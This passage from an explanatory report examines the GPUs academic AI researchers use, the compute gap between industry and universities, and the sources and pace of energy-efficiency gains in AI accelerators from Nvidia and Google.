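Measuring hardware use as a share of papers corrects for growth in the number of papers. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) used software to extract GPU models and numbers from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language processing. The software identified chips well when checked against 400 papers labelled by hand. For the largest setup in each paper, they multiplied the chip's peak FP16 or BF16 speed by the number of chips.

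| Papers at three language conferences | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share naming an identifiable chip | about 30% | 57% |
| Most common chip | V100 | A100 |
| Share using one or two GPUs | 49.5% | 35.9% |
| Median peak speed of the setup (trillion FLOP/s) | about 91 | 1,248 |
| Median memory of the largest card | about 16 GB | nearly 48 GB |

The last three rows cover only papers that gave the relevant details. The median setup became almost 14 times as fast between 2020 and 2025, going from slower than a single V100 to exactly the speed of four A100s. The A100 overtook the V100 in 2023 and was still ahead in 2025, when the H100 had been on sale for about three years. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more, and setups of 33 or more stayed rare throughout.

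The memory row shows that by 2025 roughly half of these papers used a card with more than 32 GB, the maximum on any GeForce gaming card. Chen and colleagues found that the RTX A6000, a 48 GB workstation card, was among the models that had become more visible.

These figures come from language research, where models are unusually large, so they probably overstate the shift for machine learning as a whole. They also leave out papers that only call a company's model over the internet, although those experiments run on datacentre chips. Hardware is a weak guide to energy use. Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers that reported GPUs, and only 92 gave any indication of how much computing took place, such as hours or number of runs.

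### What researchers can get

Surveys can include researchers whose papers don't name the hardware they used. The earliest large one, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023), reports answers that 312 language researchers gave in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Of the 229 who estimated how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight. The 87.8% with the fewest GPUs held 9.7% of the total, about five each, while 15 people with more than 100 each held 85.6%. Of all respondents, 57.4% had been unable to run an important experiment in the past year for lack of computing power.

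Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed academics about their hardware in April 2024. Only 50 people from 35 institutions answered, most of them PhD students who had seen the survey on social media or in academic chat groups. The typical respondent could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time. The most common models were Nvidia's RTX 3090 (gaming), RTX A6000 (workstation) and A100 (datacentre). 50% more respondents had access to datacentre cards than to gaming or workstation cards, and one in ten had H100s.

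The academics surveyed almost never rented GPUs, because renting cost much more than buying. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. About 85% of respondents had no cloud budget at all. But those using owned machines had to queue, at times for two to three days according to one respondent, and 41% could not link several machines together for one job. One professor at an American liberal arts college had only a desktop with four RTX 3090s.

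Hao and colleagues' survey, run in late 2024, found that in every year from 2022 the median paper used four GPUs and most projects used between one and eight. The mean was 46 because a few very large projects raised it. Together with the 2021 survey and the conference papers from 2025, this suggests that the ordinary research group has kept using a handful of GPUs and replaced them with better ones.

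### What those cards can train

Khandelwal and colleagues then tested what such hardware could do. They timed a few training steps on each kind of card, using published models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and their original training recipes, and from this worked out how long a full run would take. For each combination of model and hardware, they tried up to 22 ways of saving memory and kept the fastest.

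With default software settings, training took about six times as long as dividing the number of operations by the hardware's peak speed would predict, and 9 of 20 combinations of language models and multi-card machines did not work. With the best settings found in a search, all 20 worked and training was 4.3 times as fast on average. Training Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on four A100s took 18 days instead of 41.

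The table gives the best times for the Pythia language models on machines with eight cards. Khandelwal and colleagues collected the machine prices, which include the server. The cost per run spreads the price over five years of constant use and leaves out electricity.

| Eight cards | Machine price | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 6.9 billion | Cost per 1-billion run | Cost per 6.9-billion run |
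|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $20,900 | 3 days | 30 days | 1,250 days | $340 | $14,300 |
| RTX A6000 | $48,900 | 4 days | 22 days | 264 days | $590 | $7,100 |
| A100 | $162,500 | 2 days | 9 days | 77 days | $800 | $6,900 |
| H100 | $250,500 | 1 day | 4 days | 32 days | $550 | $4,400 |

For the smallest model, the gaming cards are nearly as good as A100s. At a billion parameters, they take more than three times as long as the A100s and seven times as long as the H100s, but their runs are still the cheapest of the four. At 6.9 billion parameters, the RTX 3090s need more than three years, 39 times as long as the H100s, and the cost advantage has reversed. The amount of arithmetic grows by the same factor for every card, so most of the change comes from the RTX 3090's small memory.

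At 2024 prices, a datacentre chip therefore became cost-effective for training from scratch somewhere between one and seven billion parameters. Few academics were training models that large. Of the respondents, 17% trained models with fewer than a billion parameters from scratch, while 70–80% used their GPUs for fine-tuning, running finished models and training small ones. They may still have wanted to do more. Two-thirds rated their institution's computing at three out of five or lower, and Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that most would run more expensive experiments if they could.

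### The divide between companies and universities

Universities have largely stopped producing the models that use the most compute. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined 650 notable models and identified the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams produced about 81%. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released that year, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

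How far the hardware gap between industry and academia extends below the top depends on what is compared. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. They found that groups with industry authors used hardware five times as powerful as the rest, and that about 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best academic ones. Lee and colleagues surveyed individuals the same year and found no statistically significant difference in GPUs between any two job sectors. They attributed the apparent industry lead to extreme outliers, about 6% of respondents, and found that researchers at small companies had among the fewest GPUs.

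The two results can be reconciled, because an average over papers gives a lot of weight to a few enormous setups, while a survey that mixes startups with Google dilutes the effect of the large companies. Chen and colleagues found a figure between the two. After allowing for year, topic and conference, language papers with an industry author reported about 85% more GPU capability than other language papers. A typical company researcher has perhaps twice the hardware of a typical academic, and the thousandfold gaps are between a few laboratories and everyone else, including most of industry.

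Governments have tried to narrow the gap by giving academics shared computing power, through the National AI Research Resource in the United States and the AI Research Resource in Britain. Germany's JUPITER has 24,000 GH200s, modules that join an H100-generation GPU to a CPU, according to Air Street Press. That is more chips than Meta used for Llama 3.1. Swiss universities share about 10,000 chips of the same generation. But the largest known AI datacentre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly 30 times JUPITER's. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

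Academics have adjusted by working on models that companies release. The number of NeurIPS papers studying Google's open model BERT more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. In the collection that Hao and colleagues assembled, 13% of papers were mainly about training a foundation model from scratch, 36% about adapting an existing one and 49% about running one. Academics don't seem to lose much recognition by doing this. Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in GPU capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking among papers on the same topic from the same year.

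### Whether consumer cards lost their place

Datacentre chips quickly replaced consumer cards for notable models, but they have only partly replaced them in ordinary research. Many university groups that might once have bought GeForce cards now use A100s on a shared cluster, and some others use workstation cards. However, Air Street Press projected that the number of papers naming the RTX 4090, a consumer card, would grow 30% in 2025, while the number naming any Nvidia chip would fall 13%. The number naming the RTX 3090 was falling, but it had peaked only in 2024, four years after the card's release.

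The RTX 4090, a consumer card, was unusually common in papers on 3D models and unusually rare in papers on large language models, which favoured the H100 and AMD's datacentre chips. Outside formal research, consumer cards are even more common. Among the 100 most popular setups that Hugging Face users list on their profiles, datacentre and professional cards made up only about 7.7% of reports. That figure surely understates researchers' use of such cards, since they tend not to list a shared cluster as their own machine, but it shows that many people still build and run models at home.

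Graphics research offers a contrast with machine learning because its results often end up in software that has to run on ordinary people's computers. *Towards a sustainable use of GPUs in Graphics Research* (Yu, Michel and colleagues, 2025) collected the GPUs named in 888 papers from SIGGRAPH, the field's main conference, between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 20% of consumers had access to 87% of those GPUs when the papers came out. Graphics researchers also choose the newest and most powerful hardware, though their field has no equivalent of a 10,000-chip training run. Researchers' preference for better cards is therefore older and more general than the race to build large language models.

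The evidence better fits a new tier of hardware added above the old one than a straight replacement, with the typical university lab moving part of the way up. Most researchers still use small setups of one to eight GPUs, often gaming cards, but these setups perform only a tiny share of the operations. An RTX 4090 running all year at half its peak BF16 speed performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, so about 190,000 of them would need a full year to match the single training run behind Grok 4. Most of the electricity used for training therefore depends on the efficiency of datacentre chips.

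## Why newer accelerators use less energy per operation

A transistor uses energy every time it switches, and the H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to Wccftech. Only part of that switching does arithmetic, while the rest fetches and decodes instructions, moves numbers around the chip and reads memory. Transistors also leak a little current while they are off, so even idle circuits use some energy.

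The rated energy of the fastest operation on Nvidia's server chips fell from 47 pJ on the K40 in 2013 to 0.08 pJ on the B300 in 2025. A large part of the fall came from making the operation smaller, by using numbers with fewer bits. Engineers also reduced the energy needed to switch transistors and cut much of the work around the arithmetic.

### Where the joules go

*Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014), by Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, lists how much energy the main activities in a chip use. His figures are for chips with 45-nanometre transistors, which manufacturers introduced around 2008. The figures below come from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a conference talk by Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist.

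| Activity (45-nanometre chip) | Energy |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 pJ |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 pJ |
| Multiply two 32-bit integers | 3.1 pJ |
| Add two FP16 numbers | 0.4 pJ |
| Multiply two FP16 numbers | 1.1 pJ |
| Add two FP32 numbers | 0.9 pJ |
| Multiply two FP32 numbers | 3.7 pJ |
| Read 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 pJ |
| Read 32 bits from main memory | 640 pJ |

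An FP32 multiplication and the addition that follows it together use 4.6 pJ. Reading the two factors and the running total from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits takes 15 pJ. Fetching one of those numbers from main memory takes 640 pJ, enough for 139 multiply-add pairs.

Processing instructions also uses energy. Dally estimates that a GPU uses about 30 pJ, on the same 45-nanometre scale, to fetch and decode one instruction and collect its inputs. A CPU uses far more. The ARM A-15, a CPU core from the early 2010s, uses about 250 pJ per instruction on 28-nanometre transistors, of which a 16-bit integer addition accounts for only 0.03 pJ. Leakage is harder to express per operation because it depends on time. A chip that finishes a job sooner leaks less energy per operation.

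An accelerator stripped of nearly all general-purpose machinery still uses energy to move data. Nvidia researchers built a small experimental accelerator that does little except neural-network arithmetic. The arithmetic used 47% of its energy, and moving data used the rest, mostly to read and write small on-chip memories.

Google engineers later updated Horowitz's list for 7-nanometre chips. On average, an operation took 2.6 times less energy than at 45 nanometres, according to a summary by Cadence, which sells chip-design software. Reading on-chip memory took only 1.3 to 2.4 times less energy, while reading main memory took 6.3 times less, thanks to new ways of packaging it. If designers had changed only the transistors, on-chip memory would now take a larger share of a chip's energy than it did in 2008.

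### Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers

A circuit multiplies two binary numbers by long multiplication, multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other and adding up the results. Doubling the number of digits in both numbers therefore quadruples the work. For floating-point numbers, the circuit multiplies only the fractions, which hold the digits, and adds the exponents, which mark the position of the point. Before multiplying, it restores the leading 1 that the format leaves out of each fraction to save space.

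| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Digits to multiply | One-digit products | Worst rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 24 | 576 | 0.000006% |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 121 | 0.05% |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 64 | 0.4% |
| FP8 (most common version) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 6% |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20% |

The rounding errors apply to numbers within the format's normal range. One more bit, for the sign, completes each format.

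Horowitz's figures fit the square rule fairly well. An 8-bit integer multiplication uses 15.5 times less energy than a 32-bit one, close to the predicted factor of 16. Going from FP32 to FP16 cuts the energy of a multiplication by a factor of 3.4, less than the predicted 4.8 (576/121), because the circuit also has to handle exponents and rounding. The same change cuts the energy of an addition by a factor of only 2.3.

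Halving the number of bits cuts a multiplier's energy use to about a quarter, but it only about halves a whole chip's rated energy per operation. The energy needed to move a number is proportional to its length, so halving the bits only halves that energy. In training, the chip also usually keeps its running totals in 32 bits, whatever the length of the numbers being multiplied, so the adder that updates those totals does not shrink.

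BF16 has a short fraction partly because of software Google was already using. Norman Jouppi, a leading designer of Google's TPUs, recalls in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025) that the company's programs trained in FP32 but saved space by storing only the first 16 bits of each number. The TPU team realised that the multipliers could take these 16-bit numbers, keep every digit of each product and add the products up in FP32. This gave the same results as the existing software with much smaller multipliers. Ordinary FP16 would have needed larger multipliers and covered too narrow a range of magnitudes.

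### One instruction for many operations

Tensor Cores and their equivalents in other chips do more arithmetic per instruction, which spreads the energy used to handle each instruction over more operations. The table uses Dally's 45-nanometre figures for three GPU instructions that work on FP16 numbers. Nvidia added the four-pair instruction around 2015 and the matrix instruction, which runs on Tensor Cores, in 2017.

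| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic | Fetching, decoding and collecting inputs | Total per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add pair | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Four pairs | 8 | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| Multiply two 4 × 4 matrices | 128 | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

The matrix instruction uses one-fourteenth of the energy per operation of the instruction for a single pair of numbers, although the arithmetic itself takes no less energy. It also needs fewer inputs, because its two matrices contain only 32 numbers, while doing the same 64 multiplications one at a time would mean fetching 128.

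Google's TPUs use a systolic array, a grid of multiply-add circuits that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. The software loads one matrix into the grid, one number per cell. The numbers of the other matrix enter at one edge and move one cell each clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the passing number by its stored one, adds the result to a running total from a neighbouring cell and passes the new total on. The chip reads each of these moving numbers from memory once and uses it in every cell along its path.

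The grid in TPU v2, Google's first training chip, has 128 rows and 128 columns and performs 32,768 operations per clock cycle. Jouppi says that a grid with 256 rows and 256 columns uses each fetched number more than 100 times and has less than a tenth of a CPU's overhead per operation.

Reducing instruction overhead further would save little more energy. In a 2026 lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* at the National University of Singapore, Dally put this overhead at about 11% for Nvidia's current GPUs, so eliminating it entirely would save only about a tenth of the energy.

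### Smaller transistors and the end of Dennard scaling

Switching a transistor on and off uses energy equal to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors have less capacitance. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard worked out what would happen if manufacturers lowered the voltage in step with the size, as Horowitz, Alon and colleagues recount in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*. Each new generation of transistors was about 0.7 times as wide as the last, so the energy per switch would fall to 0.7 × 0.7², or about 0.34, of its old value. Each square millimetre of chip would use the same power, even though it held more transistors and switched them faster.

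Jouppi dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. To lower a transistor's supply voltage without slowing it down, manufacturers must also lower its threshold voltage, the voltage at which it turns on. A lower threshold lets much more current leak through when the transistor is off. This leakage depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor does not reduce it, so manufacturers stopped lowering the voltage much. At a fixed voltage, making a transistor 0.7 times as wide cuts the energy per operation by only a factor of 1.4. An engineer whose conference remarks were quoted by insideHPC put the actual gain in performance per watt at about 1.3 times per generation, down from 2.8 times before.

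Nvidia's record is consistent with that estimate. Its chips moved from 28-nanometre to 4-nanometre manufacturing between 2012 and 2024, in four steps on Dally's chart. Four gains of 1.3 times multiply to 2.9, close to the threefold improvement in performance per watt that Dally credits to manufacturing. Dennard's rules would have given an improvement of about 60 times. The names of the generations overstate the progress, because the spacing of the wires shrank by a factor of slightly less than three while the name went from 28 to 4.

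### Memory closer to the processor

Much of the energy used to read main memory goes into charging the wires that carry the signals. These wires are centimetres long for GDDR memory but only millimetres long for HBM. HBM's wider connection also lets each wire run at a lower speed. Nvidia's top datacentre chips have used HBM since 2016.

Dividing Horowitz's 640 pJ by Google's 6.3-fold improvement gives about 100 pJ to read 32 bits from memory. Karfakis and colleagues' figure for the A100 is 105 pJ per byte, or 420 pJ for 32 bits, about four times as much. Part of the difference probably comes from moving the data across the chip after it arrives. At 105 pJ per byte, an A100 reading its memory at the full 1.6 TB/s would use about 170 of its rated 400 watts on those reads.

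Reading from memory uses a lot of energy, but in matrix multiplication the chip can use each number many times before fetching the next, which spreads that energy over many operations. Designers increasingly depend on this reuse. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory speed per chip rose about tenfold over five generations of TPU, while BF16 speed rose about fiftyfold. To run at full speed, TPU v2 had to do 66 BF16 operations for every byte it read, and Ironwood, the 2025 chip, has to do 316. If a program does fewer, the arithmetic circuits spend time waiting for data, and the chip still leaks energy while they wait.

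### More silicon at a lower voltage

A circuit needs a higher voltage to run faster, and energy per switch rises with the square of the voltage. A designer can therefore save energy by using more circuits and running each more slowly. Nvidia's researchers tested this on an experimental chip for 4-bit arithmetic, which ran at voltages from 1.05 down to 0.46. By the square rule, each switch should use about a fifth as much energy at the lowest voltage as at the highest. But the clock slowed from 1,760 MHz to 152 MHz, so it would take about twelve chips at the low setting to match one at the high setting. Few buyers would pay for twelve times the silicon to save four-fifths of the switching energy, so commercial chips use this method only in part.

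Blackwell, Nvidia's 2024 generation, seems to save energy in a similar but milder way, by using more silicon and running it more gently. Manufacturing machines can print only a limited area at once, and the H100 nearly fills it. Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon (dies) of about that size into one GPU. Per die, the B200 does about 14% more FP8 operations per second than the H100 and draws about 500 watts instead of 700. The two chips use almost the same manufacturing process, so smaller transistors can't explain much of the gain. The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 and 2.3 times the speed, which fits the gentler design. Improvements to the circuits may also account for some of the saving.

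### Nvidia's own breakdown of the gains

Dally has twice broken down the improvement in Nvidia's GPUs since the K20X of 2012. Both versions measure the peak speed of one GPU.

| Source of the gain | To the H100 (2022) | To Blackwell (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5× | about 13× |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | 2× |
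| Two dies in one GPU | none | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | about 5,000× |

Dally did not give a number for instructions in his 2026 lecture, so the 13 comes from dividing the 5,000 by the other factors.

These figures come from the company that sells the chips, and they describe speed, which has risen much faster than efficiency. The last factor in the table, the second die, saves little or no energy because two dies use roughly twice the power of one. The K20X was rated at 235 watts, while the top version of Blackwell draws up to 1,200. Without sparsity, the K20X used about 60 pJ per FP32 operation and that version of Blackwell uses 0.12 pJ per FP4 operation, so efficiency improved 500-fold, a tenth of the headline figure.

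Outside researchers trust Dally's largest factor, shorter number formats, least as a measure of progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that comparing an old chip's FP16 speed with a new chip's FP4 speed inflates the rate of improvement to nearly double their own estimate. They also think it implausible that formats can keep getting shorter.

### Seven generations compared

The table gives the rated energy per operation for the main datacentre chip of each generation. The speeds exclude sparsity, and the FP32 figures are for the ordinary cores, without Tensor Cores.

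| Chip | New feature | Rated power | Top speed (trillion FLOP/s) | FP32 | FP16 or BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K40 (2013) | | 235 W | 5 | 47 pJ | | | |
| P100 (2016) | FP16, HBM | 300 W | 21 | 28 pJ | 14 pJ | | |
| V100 (2017) | Tensor Cores | 300 W | 125 | 19 pJ | 2.4 pJ | | |
| A100 (2020) | BF16 | 400 W | 312 | 21 pJ | 1.3 pJ | | |
| H100 (2022) | FP8 | 700 W | 1,979 | 10 pJ | 0.71 pJ | 0.35 pJ | |
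| B300 (2025) | FP4, two dies | 1,100 W | 13,500 | 15 pJ | 0.49 pJ | 0.24 pJ | 0.08 pJ |
| Rubin (2026) | faster FP8 and FP4 | 1,800–2,300 W | 35,000 | | 0.45–0.58 pJ | 0.10–0.13 pJ | 0.05–0.07 pJ |

The B300's FP8 figure of 0.24 pJ, for example, is 1,100 watts divided by 4,500 trillion operations per second. The B300's speeds are one-eighth of Nvidia's totals for an eight-chip server board, and Rubin's come from Nvidia's figures for a datacentre with 40,000 chips. Rubin's rated power is uncertain, and the range comes from AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, which gives approximate values for two power settings. Blackwell's B200 introduced FP4 and the two-die design a year before the B300.

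Energy per operation fell only about threefold between the K40 and the B300 for arithmetic that used neither shorter formats nor matrix instructions (the FP32 column). This matches Dally's estimate of the gain from smaller transistors. The FP32 figures for recent chips may be too high, because a program that leaves the Tensor Cores idle may never reach the chip's rated power.

The largest single reduction in energy per 16-bit operation came in 2017, when the V100 did six times as many FP16 operations per second as the P100 at the same rated power, mostly because of its Tensor Cores. Efficiency at 16 bits improved a further fivefold over the next eight years.

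Rubin is about as energy-efficient as the B300 in BF16, and may be slightly less efficient at its higher power setting, but it is about twice as efficient in FP8. Each earlier Nvidia chip ran FP8 at twice its BF16 speed, while Rubin runs it at more than four times, evidently because Nvidia added circuits for short formats. A laboratory that still trains in BF16 will save little or no energy per operation by moving from the B300 to Rubin.

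Performance per watt of Google's chips rose 29-fold between TPU v2 in 2017 and Ironwood in 2025, according to Jouppi and colleagues, who work for Google. Ironwood's use of FP8 accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of about 15 came at a fixed format, since TPUs had used BF16 from the start, compared with a fixed-format gain of about five for Nvidia over the same years. Google had more room to improve because TPU v2 did 46 trillion BF16 operations per second, while Nvidia's V100 did 125 trillion in FP16 at a similar rated power.

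### How much of the gain from the H100 to the B300 is a change of format

The fastest format on an H100 is FP8, at 0.35 pJ per operation. The fastest on a B300 is FP4, at 0.08 pJ. Nvidia could therefore truthfully advertise a 4.3-fold improvement. It has two parts:

- In FP8 on both chips, energy per operation fell from 0.35 to 0.24 pJ, an improvement of 1.45 times.
- On the B300 alone, switching from FP8 to FP4 cuts it from 0.24 to 0.08 pJ, an improvement of 3 times.

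The gains from the newer chip and the change of format multiply to 4.3. On a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for factors that multiply, the format contributes about three-quarters of the gain. A laboratory that trained in BF16 on H100s and now trains in FP8 on B300s would see a 2.9-fold improvement, with about 35% from the chip and 65% from the format on the same scale.

The fixed-format gain depends on the version of the B300. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* gives the chip's rated power as 1,200 watts instead of 1,100, which would reduce the gain to 1.33 times. Nvidia also sells a faster version that draws up to 1,400 watts and does 5,000 trillion FP8 operations per second, for a gain of 1.26 times over the H100.

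Switching from FP8 to FP4 triples the B300's speed instead of doubling it because Nvidia sacrificed speed in other kinds of arithmetic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, the B300's redesigned Tensor Cores do up to 50% more FP4 operations than the B200's but are slower at 8-bit integer and 64-bit arithmetic. Both are about 96% slower, according to Nvidia's specifications. The two chips have the same FP8 speed, but the B300 draws about 100 watts more, so it uses about 10% more energy per FP8 operation than the B200. When the number format is held fixed, all of the efficiency gain over the H100 came with the B200.

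### What an operation in a short format is worth

An FP8 operation does less work than an FP32 operation because its result carries less information. For the same reason, a training run of 10²⁶ FP4 operations does less work than one of 10²⁶ FP32 operations. Comparing the two runs is fair only if they produce equally good models.

Neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding because each output is a sum of thousands of products, and many of the rounding errors cancel out. Training software also uses short formats only for the big matrix multiplications and adds the updates to a 32-bit copy of the parameters. An FP8 training run therefore uses a mixture of formats, with most of the arithmetic in FP8.

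The best-known large test is DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained largely in FP8 and released in December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on smaller models and found that the training loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, differed by less than 0.25%. Two runs that start from different random numbers would be expected to differ by about as much. The company kept some parts of the network, including the attention step, in longer formats. It also had to add steps to keep the running totals accurate, which used some of the time that FP8 saved.

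FP4 needs more help to stay accurate, and Nvidia's version, NVFP4, relies on two methods that Dally explained in the NUS120 lecture. The first is to choose the range of values that FP4's sixteen codes cover. Most of the numbers in a neural network are close to zero, with a few far larger. Stretching the codes to reach the largest number leaves wide gaps where most of the numbers are, so the software reduces extreme values to a limit and spaces the codes more closely below it. Dally says that a well-chosen limit makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

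The other method, vector scaling, gives each group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor instead of using one factor for a whole layer. A group of only small numbers can then use all sixteen codes, which Dally says is equivalent to about one more bit of precision. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, so an NVFP4 number occupies 4.5 bits. Moving it takes slightly more than half the energy of moving an FP8 number.

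The evidence that models can train in FP4 is newer and comes mostly from Nvidia. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter language model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and again in FP8. The FP4 version scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and the FP8 version scored 62.62%. This is a careful comparison at a realistic length of training, but the model was far smaller than a frontier model, and Nvidia sells the chips that benefit. Nvidia now lists a separate FP4 training speed for Rubin, so it clearly expects customers to train in FP4.

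Small losses of quality would reduce the saving. If a model trained in FP4 needed 10% more tokens to match one trained in FP8, the B300's threefold advantage per operation would shrink to 2.7 times for the whole run.

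## How fast energy efficiency has improved

Published estimates of how quickly accelerators become more energy efficient range from 26% to 55% a year. Compounded over ten years, those rates give improvements of about tenfold and eightyfold. The estimates differ mainly because they cover different chips and number formats. All of them divide a chip's peak speed by its rated power, so none measures efficiency on real jobs.

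### Three estimates

| Estimate | Chips | Arithmetic | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 accelerators used in well-known machine learning work, 2010–2023 | FP32 on ordinary cores | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading GPUs and TPUs | FP16 on Tensor Cores or their equivalents | 40% | 2 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia's top datacentre GPU of each year, 2007–2025 | Fastest 16-bit arithmetic available | 55.4% | 1.57 years |

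Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of the doubling time for energy efficiency has an uncertainty range of 2.7 to 3.3 years. Epoch AI also found that efficiency doubled every 2.7 years across 1,948 GPUs of all kinds released between 2006 and 2021, so the chips that machine learning researchers chose were not improving any faster than GPUs in general. It measured efficiency in FP32 because nearly every chip supports that format, while only eight chips in the sample had Tensor Cores or similar units for FP16.

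FP32 efficiency is a poor guide to AI training, which mostly runs on the matrix units. The most efficient chip in the 2023 sample was the L40, at 0.30 trillion FP32 operations per second per watt. That is three times the H100's figure, although the H100 is far better at training. Ordinary FP32 efficiency tripled between Nvidia's K40 and its B300, a gain of only about 10% a year.

Epoch AI switched to 16-bit matrix arithmetic for its 2024 estimate. The most efficient chip was then Meta's MTIA, designed for the company's own datacentres, at 2.1 trillion operations per second per watt, 1.5 times the H100's figure. In November 2026 Epoch AI repeated the 40% rate but gave a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29% a year. In its own example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year, which is closer to the slower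 rate.

Del Sozzo and colleagues, at MIT's FutureTech group, collected data on 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs and picked each year's fastest chip for which they could find a price. They used FP32 speeds for chips made before 2016, which had no FP16 circuits, and Tensor Core speeds from 2017 onwards. They left out sparsity and fitted a steady growth rate to the 18 chips they had picked.

The speed of these chips grew 68.7% a year and their rated power grew 8.6% a year, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025, which gives the 55% yearly gain in efficiency (1.687 / 1.086 = 1.55). Across all 102 GPUs, rated power grew only 4.6% a year, because 60 of them are rated between 200 and 300 watts, and 300 watts is about the most that a plug-in card can draw without special cabling. AMD's chips are comparable in efficiency. Its fastest of 2025, the MI355X, does 1.12 times as many FP16 operations per second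 as the B300 but has 1.27 times the rated power, so it is about 12% less efficient.

Energy efficiency has improved much less for programs limited by memory bandwidth. The memory bandwidth per watt of Nvidia's top chips grew 19.4% a year, taking almost four years to double.

### Why the estimates differ

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their growth rates exceed Epoch AI's. First, the database behind Epoch AI's trends, *Machine learning hardware*, now covers over 180 accelerators from many manufacturers, including chips that few people use, and a fitted trend gives each of them as much weight as the H100. Second, Epoch AI tracks ordinary cores and Tensor Cores separately, while Del Sozzo and colleagues join them into one series. They argue that the two compete for space on the same chip, so a buyer gets whichever mix the designers chose.

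From 2007 to 2025, the efficiency of Nvidia's top chip rose about a thousandfold, or 47% a year. Joining the series is a reasonable way to describe what buyers could get, but it counts one-time improvements as part of a yearly rate. The largest was the sixfold step from the P100 to the V100 in 2017, without which the other 17 years average about 35%. The fitted rate is higher, at 55.4%, because a jump in the middle of a period raises the slope of a fitted line more than it raises the end-to-end average.

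How fast efficiency has improved since Tensor Cores arrived depends on which number formats are compared. The table starts with the V100's efficiency in FP16, the fastest floating-point format on any Nvidia chip in 2017, and ends with the B300 in 2025.

| Format on the B300 | Efficiency compared with the V100 | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 4.9× | 22% | 3.5 years |
| FP8 | 9.8× | 33% | 2.4 years |
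| FP4 | 29× | 53% | 1.6 years |

Every row compares the same two chips. With 16-bit arithmetic on both, energy efficiency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any of the three published rates. Ending the comparison at the B200, which has the same BF16 speed as the B300 and a lower rated power, raises the gain only to 27% a year. Nvidia has kept up the 55% pace since 2017 only if an FP4 operation is treated as equal to an FP16 one.

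Epoch AI reported a similar split for speed when it launched its database. Raw operations per second had grown around 20% a year, and Tensor Cores and shorter number formats had added the rest of the gain.

### Google's five generations

Google's record is a useful check because the same company designed, installed and used all the chips. Its TPUs work in pods, large groups of chips joined by Google's own links. Jouppi and colleagues compare the pods of all five generations that Google built for training. The last three columns show each pod relative to TPU v2.

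| Pod | Chips | Peak speed | Rated power | Peak speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 (2017) | 256 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TPU v3 (2018) | 1,024 | 10 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| TPU v4 (2021) | 4,096 | 100 | 20 | 4.9 |
| TPU v5p (2023) | 8,960 | 350 | 67 | 5.2 |
| Ironwood (2025) | 9,216 | 3,600 | 123 | 29.3 |

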